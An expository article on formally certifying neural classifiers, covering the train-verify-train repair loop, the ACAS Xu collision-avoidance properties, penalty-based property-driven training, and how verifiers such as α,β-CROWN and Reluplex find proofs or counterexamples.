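# Certifying neural classifiers after training: the train-verify-train loop and why it may never end

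## What certifying a classifier means, and the train-verify-train loop

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Spam filters and programs that name the object in a photograph are both classifiers. In a neural classifier, a neural network computes the scores. A training algorithm fits the network to examples, so no programmer writes the rules for computing them. The trained classifier can be very accurate and still give a dangerous answer on an input nobody tested. Certifying a neural classifier means proving mathematically that it obeys a stated safety rule on every input the rule covers.

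Engineers usually try to certify a classifier after training it. In the train-verify-train loop, they run a program that looks for violations of a rule the classifier must follow, retrain the network on any violations found, and check again. In general, the loop is not guaranteed to end with a proof that the classifier follows the rule, so a developer may have to choose between shelving the classifier and using it without a proof.

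### Networks, logits and training

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The networks studied in this area mostly use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. The last layer outputs scores called logits.

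Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden nodes, two classes and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₂ − h₁

For the input (3, 4) the hidden nodes are 0 and 2, the logits are −2 and 2, and the network predicts class 2.

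Training starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and the algorithm repeatedly shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples that they kept out of training.

### Specifications, certificates and test scores

A specification is a formal rule saying which outputs are allowed for every input in a stated set. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, write it as a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. A network f meets the specification when, for every input x,

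P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

An input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q is a counterexample. Inputs outside P can produce any output without violating the specification. One common specification is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for all inputs within a given distance of a particular input.

A specification might require the small network above to predict class 2 whenever each input number lies within 0.5 of its value in (3, 4). Over that square, x₁ − 2x₂ is at most 3.5 − 7 = −3.5, so h₁ is always 0. The other sum, 2x₁ − x₂, is at least 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so h₂ is always positive. So y₂ = h₂ exceeds y₁ = −h₂ at every point of the square. This argument is a certificate, which is a proof that a given network meets a given specification on every input in a stated set. It covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require running the network on any of them.

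If we widen the square to a distance of 1, it includes the point (2, 5), where both hidden nodes and both logits are 0, so class 2 no longer has the higher logit. The faulty corner takes up one sixteenth of the square, so ten random test points would all miss it about half the time. A network can therefore score perfectly on a finite test sample and still have a violation between the sampled points. A certificate rules the violation out, but only for the inputs in P and these exact parameters, so retraining the network voids it.

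For networks of realistic size, people leave the proof to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find a counterexample. A complete verifier always does one or the other, given enough time. Some verifiers are early-exit verifiers, which return the first counterexample they find rather than searching for the worst. A falsifier, also called an attack, only searches for counterexamples, and its failure to find one does not prove that none exist. An uncertified classifier is one in use for which no proof exists, whether or not it is safe. Assurance is justified confidence, from proof, testing or design, that a system is safe enough for its use, and the developers of an uncertified classifier may still have some.

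### The running example: ACAS Xu

Much of the research on this problem has used the same test case, ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. It advises an aircraft (the ownship) how to turn when another (the intruder) comes near. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how neural networks came to be used in the system. Its advice was stored as a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Shrinking the table 180-fold left 600 million scores, one for each of five advisories in each of 120 million situations. That still took more than 2 GB, and the researchers wanted something under 120 MB that would run on older avionics hardware.

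So they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. One large network did this well but took fifty times as long as a table lookup, and they replaced it with 45 small ones. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Together they need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs:

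- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Because the sensors are imperfect, the system averages each advisory's score over several possible positions of the aircraft before picking the best, so the full ranking of the scores matters as well as the top one.

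In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, slightly fewer than the 1.472 for the table they imitated. Julian and colleagues still wrote that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and they pointed to formal proof as the way to get that guarantee.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had already begun that work with a complete verifier for ReLU networks. They wrote down ten safety properties for the 45 networks, and these have since become a standard benchmark. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. In the convention that the highest score wins (the original networks use the lowest), it reads:

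- P: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
- Q: y_clear < y_weak-left, or y_clear < y_weak-right, or y_clear < y_strong-left, or y_clear < y_strong-right

In words, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. The intruder is within about three and a half degrees of dead ahead, and since ψ can be at most π, its heading is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. The property applies to 42 of the networks and excludes three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

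Most of the other properties have the same form. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and another forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Nine of the ten constrain only the order of the scores. The exception puts a fixed limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower.

Property 3 forbids one answer but does not determine which of the other four is correct. The network still has to learn which way to turn from the training data, so it can meet the specification and be inaccurate. Even a certificate for all ten properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on these early prototype networks concerns the output for a single moment. Collision avoidance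 depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them, so a proof about it has to include that motion.

### The loop and where it came from

For property 8, which limits the advice after a "weak left" when vertical separation is large, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample, and they wrote that retraining would deal with it. Written out as an algorithm, this plan is the train-verify-train loop:

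1. Train the network on examples, and start an empty list S.
2. Run the verifier. If it proves the specification, stop: the network has a certificate.
3. If it returns a counterexample, add the counterexample to S.
4. Change the parameters so that the network meets the specification at every input in S, at the least cost in performance. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 is counterexample removal. Repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a specification it violated. Termination means that the loop stops after finitely many rounds with a certificate. This differs from convergence, which means that the parameters approach a limit. The parameters can keep approaching a limit forever while the verifier continues to find violations.

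An early procedure related to the loop appeared in 2010 in Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, which reported what they believed to be the first formal verification of a learned function of this kind. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the start of the field. Their network predicted the position of a robot arm along one axis from six joint angles, so it was not a classifier. It had three hidden nodes and was trained on 141 examples. The safety rule required the prediction to stay within 0.35 metres of the centre.

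They replaced the network with a coarser function whose output range always contains the network's true output, so a proof that the coarse function obeys a rule also holds for the network. This method can produce false alarms, which are inputs where the coarse function breaks the rule but the network does not. After a false alarm, their tool made the approximation finer, and a second version also added the input to the training data and retrained the network. The loop therefore already included retraining, but only on false alarms, because a real counterexample ended the run with the verdict "unsafe".

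Retraining lowered the tightest bound they could prove from 0.575 metres to 0.45. Adding inputs by hand, with the correct answers taken from a simulator, lowered it to 0.355, but they never proved the 0.35 they wanted. They also noticed that after adding one example and retraining, they could sometimes no longer prove a bound they had proved before. The network took only 0.64 seconds to train.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) credits Goldberger and colleagues with the modern form of the loop, which uses real counterexamples. In their version, step 4 looks for the smallest change to the original network's weights that corrects every input on the list at once. They tried it on an ACAS Xu network with a known violation, changing only the last layer. After three modifications the verifier was still running,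 and after several days they stopped it. The run is limited evidence that the loop may never end, because the verifier had neither proved the property nor found another counterexample, so nobody knows whether the third modification had fixed the network.

Boetius and colleagues explain why the loop's design does not by itself guarantee that the loop ends. A specification is a set of infinitely many constraints, one for each input in P, and step 4 enforces only the finitely many on the list. For neural networks with specifications like those of ACAS Xu, they left open whether enforcing the listed constraints eventually ensures that the rest hold.

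### From "may not terminate" to "uncertified"

Leino and colleagues use the loop's lack of a guarantee in an argument about deployment. It has three steps:

1. Training algorithms do not guarantee a safe classifier.
2. The train-verify-train loop may not terminate.
3. So a developer is likely to be forced to deploy an uncertified classifier.

The conclusion is about what is likely, so it does not follow from two premises about what is not guaranteed. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are not guaranteed to produce heads, but they almost certainly will. To reach the conclusion, one has to know how often the loop ends in practice and how much computation it takes. The same paper does give practical reasons against the loop, namely that verifiers have difficulty with large networks and that retraining a modern network each time verification fails takes a prohibitive amount of computation. These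 reasons would still apply if the loop were proved always to terminate.

Ordinary training can yield a certifiable network. Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 ACAS Xu networks to which it applies, with no retraining. But according to Leino and colleagues, 36 of the 45 networks break at least one of their properties. The word "forced" is also too strong, because the developer has other options. One is certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the violation instead of the loss at sampled points. Another is to correct unsafe outputs at run time, which the paper itself proposes.

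### Four ways the loop can fail

The verifier may run out of time. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network against even simple linear properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier timed out on Property 7, the ban on strong turns when vertical separation is large, which covers almost the entire input range of one network. The algorithm above has no step for a timeout, which gives neither a proof nor a counterexample to retrain on.

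Retraining may fail to remove a counterexample, sometimes because the specification contradicts itself. Leino and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires y₀ < y₁ whenever x ≤ 0.5 and y₁ < y₀ whenever x ≥ 0.5, which no output can satisfy at x = 0.5. Retraining can also fail when the rule is consistent, because the search for new parameters is non-convex, so a method that improves them step by step can get stuck before it reaches a solution. Goldberger and colleagues changed only a single layer to keep the search manageable, but this also shrinks the set of networks it can reach.

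New counterexamples may keep appearing because each change to the parameters also affects inputs that are not on the list, and can make the network violate the rule on inputs where it used to satisfy it. In the ACAS Xu run, successive counterexamples were far apart, and Goldberger and colleagues suspected that this was why the fault was so hard to correct.

The loop can also end with a certified but worse classifier. Goldberger and colleagues measured this kind of loss in accuracy on a network that read handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They looked for the smallest change to its last layer that would alter its answer on chosen images. When they measured size by the largest change to any single weight, altering one answer reduced accuracy to 87% on average, and altering five reduced it to 59%. When they measured size by the sum of all changes, the averages were 94% and 86%. The images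 were watermarks (inputs with deliberately odd labels that identify a network's owner) rather than safety violations, but the operation is close to that of step 4. In the extreme case, a network that advised a strong left turn in every situation would meet property 3 everywhere but be unusable in flight.

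## The training step: why fitting examples does not make a classifier safe

The train-verify-train loop begins with ordinary training, which makes no use of the specification. Given N examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, the algorithm looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures the error on one example. The sum contains only the N training inputs, but the specification P(x) ⇒ Q(f_θ(x)) has to hold at every x, and infinitely many inputs usually satisfy P. Two networks can agree on all N inputs, and so have the same loss, while one meets the specification and the other violates it at some other input. Learning from data alone is "agnostic to verification properties" (*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, 2026), so verification typically comes after training.

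### How small a violation can be

Suppose a network has five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, and each runs from 0 to 1. The network breaks its specification only inside a cube with sides of length 1/60. The cube's volume is (1/60)⁵, or one part in 777,600,000, which is about 1.3 billionths of the space. If a tester draws n inputs uniformly at random, the probability that at least one falls in the cube is

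1 − (1 − 1/777,600,000)ⁿ.

A million random test inputs would have about a 0.13% chance of hitting the faulty cube, and the tester would need about 539 million for an even chance. Yet the cube isn't especially narrow in any one dimension. If one of the input variables were a distance between 0 and 60,000 feet, the faulty range would be 1,000 feet long.

The volume equals the probability of failure only if the inputs in use are also uniformly distributed. Aircraft follow flight paths, and some encounters are more common than others, so a fault of this size could occur much more or much less often than its volume suggests.

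Known violations are often far larger than this cube. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, estimated what share of a specification's input region violates it. Their exact method repeatedly halves the region and uses a verifier to check whether each piece contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. It stops dividing a piece once that piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On ACAS Xu networks, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so they used a randomised version that gives a range for the share with at least 99% confidence. For property 2, the ranges for five networks all lay between 0.45% and 5.22% of the region.

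Even at a violation rate of 0.45%, a thousand random inputs from the region would miss the violation only about 1% of the time. So a tester who knows the rule and samples where it applies would quickly find faults like these, but could still miss others, such as the cube.

### Correct answers that break a rule

A classifier can also violate a specification at an input where its answer is correct. Leino and colleagues illustrate this with property 2, which applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship is flying at 1,145 or more. In that situation "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest of the five scores. Suppose the correct advisory is weak left, and the network gives these logits, in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right:

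[100, 900, 300, 140, 500]

"Weak left" has the highest score, so an accuracy test counts the output as correct, but the output breaks property 2 because "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

The low score matters because ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible positions of the aircraft. Suppose two positions are equally likely, and at the second the network gives 850 to "clear of conflict", 150 to weak left and the same scores as before to the rest. The averages are then 475 for "clear of conflict" and 525 for weak left, so the system advises a turn. If "clear of conflict" had scored 250 at the first position, which satisfies property 2, its average would have been 550 and the system would have advised no turn.

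### How often ordinary training falls short

Leino and colleagues count 36 ACAS Xu networks as unsafe, and nearly all of them violate property 2. Coincidentally, that property also applies to 36 networks. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of those violate it, while Marzari and colleagues and Boetius and colleagues report 34.

The count overstates the problem. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep preferring one even when the intruder is far away. For most of the 36, then, the written rule was stricter than necessary. The violation of property 8 is a clearer fault because the network contradicted the table it was trained to reproduce.

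A test set can easily miss a fault of that kind. The original training data is not public, so Leino and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 synthetic points drawn uniformly from the state space. None of those points had a violation that required changing the top advisory, although verification had shown that such violations exist.

Leino and colleagues tested a rule on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, which fall into 20 groups of five related classes. Their rule was that the other four classes in the top class's group must rank second to fifth. A network with standard training broke this rule on about 98% of its inputs. The network could always follow the rule without changing its top class, by reordering the rest. But the training labels name only the right class, so standard training does little to teach this order. The researchers invented the rule to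 test their method, and breaking it is not dangerous in itself.

Local robustness is a more common requirement, and ordinary training does badly on that too. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs. They measured separately whether a rule holds throughout the region around an image, whether an attack can find a violation there, and how often random inputs from the region satisfy the rule. Only the first measurement requires a verifier. For accurate networks with ordinary training, the verifier proved robustness for 0% to 1.5% of images, depending on the dataset and the definition of robustness. Between 98% and 100% of random inputs satisfied the rule, a result that Casadio and colleagues regard as deceptive. Random sampling rarely finds the violations in a space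 with hundreds of dimensions.

### Adding a penalty for violations

An obvious remedy is to include the specification in the loss. Casadio and colleagues write the new loss as

L* = αL + βL_C,

where L is the ordinary loss, L_C is a penalty for breaking the rule, and α and β set the balance between them. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses the name property-driven training for methods that train a network directly on a specification in this way.

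The penalty has to be a number that changes smoothly enough for gradient descent to reduce it. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a logical formula into such a number. One of the first designed for neural networks was DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019. In DL2, a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The result is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false.

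Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when an intruder is directly ahead. Leaving ties aside, its DL2 penalty is the product of four terms, max(0, y_clear − y_a), one for each turn advisory a. If "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the turn advisories score 3 (weak left), 2 (weak right), 4.5 (strong left) and 1 (strong right), the penalty is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 12. Raising the strong left score, which is closest to 5, reduces the penalty fastest, at a rate of 24 per unit, compared with 6 for weak left and less for the others. Once any turn advisory scores higher than "clear of conflict", the penalty is zero.

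This calculation concerns a single input, but the specification covers a whole region. Ideally, the training algorithm would use the input in the region with the largest penalty. Finding that input with certainty is at least as hard as verification, so in practice the algorithm searches for it with an attack, which starts from some point and takes small steps that increase the penalty. The attack can miss violations. Even if it finds every one, training may accept some of them in exchange for a better fit to the examples, because it minimises a weighted sum of two losses.

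### How far penalties get

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their rule limited how much any output could change when each pixel changed by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, the network was 99.3% accurate, but under attack it satisfied the rule on only 0.49% of images. Training with DL2 raised that share to 92.4% and lowered accuracy to 97.0%. A penalty based on fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, did about as well against the attack but lowered accuracy to 86.3%.

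They also used the same training method on a controller for a gliding drone, which outputs a number rather than a class. Across four rules, penalty training raised satisfaction under attack from 0–34% to 72–98%. Every penalty-trained controller passed on every random sample. The typical prediction error grew to about two to six times its original size. These experiments used no verifier, so the percentages are upper limits on how often the rules held. The paper states that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

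A classifier can withstand attacks on far more inputs than a verifier can prove safe. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small networks with several differentiable logics, including QLL, which they proposed. They then attacked the networks and ran a complete verifier with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table gives their averages over five training runs for local robustness on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.2.

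| Penalty | Accuracy | No violation found by attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The verifier found counterexamples for practically every image it checked on the networks trained with Gödel logic, even though these networks had seemed the most robust when attacked. Networks trained with three other fuzzy logics showed the same pattern. The attack had overstated their robustness because it searched for violations using the same penalty used in training. When the researchers attacked the fuzzy-logic networks with the QLL penalty instead, the share of images on which the attack failed fell from over 90% to 0.3% or less.

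Flinkow and colleagues suggest a reason. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the penalty becomes flat as soon as an input satisfies the rule. An attack that starts from such an input has no slope to follow, even if there is a violation nearby. A QLL penalty goes below zero when the rule holds, so it still shows how close the input is to breaking it. QLL also replaces "and" with a smoothed maximum,

(1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

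which puts most of the pressure on whichever part is more badly violated and some on the other. As p grows, this approaches the ordinary maximum of a and b.

When the rule is easier, training with penalties can make it provable on most images. In the 2026 experiments, one rule required the correct class of a clothing picture to outscore every class of footwear, and the reverse for pictures of footwear. The verifier proved this for 19% of the images it checked after ordinary training, 31% after training with DL2 and 97% with the best setting of QLL. Casadio and colleagues had obtained a similar increase by training for a stricter rule than they needed. They penalised any output change larger than a fixed multiple of the input change, then checked the weaker rule that the output change stays under a fixed limit. The share of images with a proof of the weaker rule rose from 0.5% to 100% for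 clothing and from 0% to 97% for traffic signs. But the verifier could not prove the stricter rule on a single image.

Each of these percentages is a share of separate specifications, one for the region around each image. A network proven to meet 97% of them still lacks a certificate for the whole set. A developer also can't tell from a low penalty which images are safe, because Flinkow and colleagues have no proven bound connecting the QLL loss to whether the rule holds. The developer still needs the verifier for that. Certified training does provide such a bound.

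### Would more data or a larger network help?

Training on attacked inputs to make a network more robust often reduces its accuracy, but Casadio and colleagues note that researchers have seen this trade-off disappear as the training set grows. A finite set of tests can even prove that the rule holds throughout the region if there is a known limit on how fast the network's scores change. If a tested point satisfies the rule with some margin, the rule also holds in a small neighbourhood around it, and enough of these neighbourhoods will cover the region.

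The input space has too many points to cover with examples. Dividing each of five inputs into 60 intervals gives 777.6 million cells, and doing the same with ten inputs gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two values per pixel would give about 10²³⁶ combinations.

The examples also have to contain the right information. More CIFAR-100 images with one label each would still not specify the order of the other 99 classes. If the desired outputs break the rule, adding more of them will teach the network to break it. Even good data does not guarantee a good fit. The ACAS Xu table covered 120 million situations, yet one network still contradicted the table on property 8.

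A larger network might well have reproduced the table more closely, but it would also have been harder to verify. Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks in their 2026 paper small because verification scales badly, and verifying them still took almost nine days of computing time, more than twice as long as training them. A developer who enlarges a network to reduce its violations may therefore end up with a safer classifier that no verifier can certify.

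## The verification step: how a proof is found, and when none comes

After training, a verifier has to settle a claim about infinitely many inputs in a finite number of steps. Most current verifiers do this by computing bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove the claim, they divide the region and try again.

### Interval bounds and splitting

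The simplest way to get such limits is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with a range and does the network's arithmetic on ranges. Take a network with one input x, two hidden nodes that both compute ReLU(x), and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output y is always 0, because it is the difference between two hidden nodes that always have the same value. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, each hidden node lies between 0 and 1. The difference between two such numbers can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the interval for y is [−1, 1]. This interval is correct but very loose, because the calculation treats the two nodes as if they could vary independently.

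Suppose the rule is that y must stay above −0.3. The rule is true, but the interval [−1, 1] is too wide to prove it. Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. If we cut [0, 1] into k equal pieces, both hidden nodes lie in the same range of width 1/k on each piece, so y lies in [−1/k, 1/k]. Two pieces give a lower limit of −0.5, which is too low. Four pieces give −0.25, which proves the rule.

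Suppose the rule is instead y ≥ 0. This is also true, but no finite number of pieces will prove it, because a piece of width w always gives a lower limit of −w. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in a working tool. When a region lies on a decision boundary, the verifier may keep returning "unknown", and a naive algorithm will subdivide the region forever.

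Splitting the inputs eventually produces a proof if the rule holds with some margin, but a thinner margin requires more pieces. The train-verify-train loop tends to create thin margins, because counterexample removal looks for the least disruptive change to the network, after which the corrected input often only just satisfies the rule. A developer can make the next proof easier by requiring some margin during retraining.

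The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of examples needed to cover the input space. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore need tighter bounds or a different way to split.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can improve its bounds by using linear functions of the input for each node instead of fixed numbers. On [0, 1], both hidden nodes of the small network equal x, so the linear bound on y is x − x = 0, which proves the rule y ≥ 0 without splitting. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, works this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

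The bounds become loose again when a ReLU can be on either side of zero. Let x run from −1 to 1. ReLU(x) now bends at 0, and we have to enclose it between two lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of the curve. For the lower line we can use αx with any slope α from 0 to 1. This gives

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side falls as low as −1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, it is −1/2 everywhere. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, hence the α in its name.

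Even with the best slope, we can't prove y ≥ 0 here, but we can by splitting the input range once, at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, both nodes equal x, and if x ≤ 0, both equal 0, so y is exactly 0 in each case. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such parts at once on a graphics processor.

### Splitting on activations, and exact methods

The last split fixed the state of a ReLU, which is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Verifiers can split on these states instead of on the inputs. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, and once every state is fixed, the network is a linear function that a standard method can check exactly. So the process must end, even when the rule holds with no margin.

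Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through a small example. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least −2.5. An approximate verifier scores each part of the problem, and a positive score proves the requirement holds for that part. The whole problem scored −2.1, but when they ran the network on the supposed counterexample, it was a false alarm. They split the problem on a ReLU and got a false alarm in each half. Splitting each half again produced two proofs, one false alarm and one real counterexample.

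Other exact methods give the whole problem to a general solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. For the small network, it would search for an x in [0, 1] with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂ and y < 0. Since the solver keeps the equations, it can derive h₁ = h₂ = x, which makes y < 0 impossible.

Mixed-integer programming does the same with inequalities and on-off switches. If the input z of a ReLU is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

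h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d and h ≤ z − l(1 − d),

where the switch d is either 0 or 1. Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0.

Exact verification can take a great deal of computation. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues tested four general SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three, but timed out whenever it had to split a problem into cases.

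Their own verifier, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, then corrects the mismatch, and splits on that ReLU only after five corrections. It also tightens the bounds on each node's value as it runs. Often, after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds were tight enough to determine the state of all the others.

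### Why some networks are hard to verify

The verification problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a network can compute this clause as

1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. To rule out in-between values, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. A specification can then state that no input makes every clause 1 and every one of these checks 0. It holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

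Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the problem remains this hard for local robustness. Deciding whether an attack on a ReLU classifier can succeed is NP-complete, and proving that none can is coNP-complete. Finding parameters that make the classifier robust is harder still, under a standard conjecture. A counterexample is a short proof that a classifier is unsafe, since anyone can check it by running the network, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every safe classifier.

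These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. So a developer can't tell from the theorem whether a particular classifier will be hard to verify, and has to try it.

### Proof, counterexample or timeout

A proof ends the loop and a counterexample starts another round of retraining, but a timeout does neither. The rule may be true but require more splitting to prove, or the network may violate it in a part the verifier hasn't reached. Retraining on the old list of counterexamples addresses neither possibility.

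After a timeout, the developer can allow more time, try another verifier, train a network that is easier to verify, or keep a partial result. VERAPAK, the tool that Davis and colleagues study, gives partial results by sorting parts of the input region into safe, unsafe and unknown. They proved that its main loop always stops, even if every call to the underlying verifier returns "unknown". But the tool guarantees this by limiting how much it subdivides the region, so it can stop with much of the region still unknown, which amounts to another timeout for the train-verify-train loop.

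Proofs usually take more work than counterexamples, because a verifier can stop at the first real counterexample but a proof has to cover every part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore examine the parts with the worst scores first. In their small example this saved two calls to the approximate verifier, and on image classifiers it made verification up to 80 times faster. The method was particularly efficient where a counterexample existed, so it should speed up the early rounds of the loop, when the network still has faults, more than the final round, which has to produce a proof.

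### What verifiers can do now

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of current tools. Each case consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

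The 94% slightly overstates how well the tools perform, because almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. In the previous year's main track, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 cases, or 95%, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the difference between the two years' percentages doesn't show a trend.

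The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
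| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every case for the largest network, VGG-16, but some of those specifications let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 cases unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude cases that a simple bounding method could already prove, so an ordinary sample of images would have been easier.

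Verification tools have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed almost 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks, and their solver timed out on the other four and on property 7. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including these, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Many of the proofs took less than three seconds, though on newer hardware. The tools found counterexamples in 47 cases, but not all of these are faults, because the competition checks properties 2, 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, including some that the original properties exempted.

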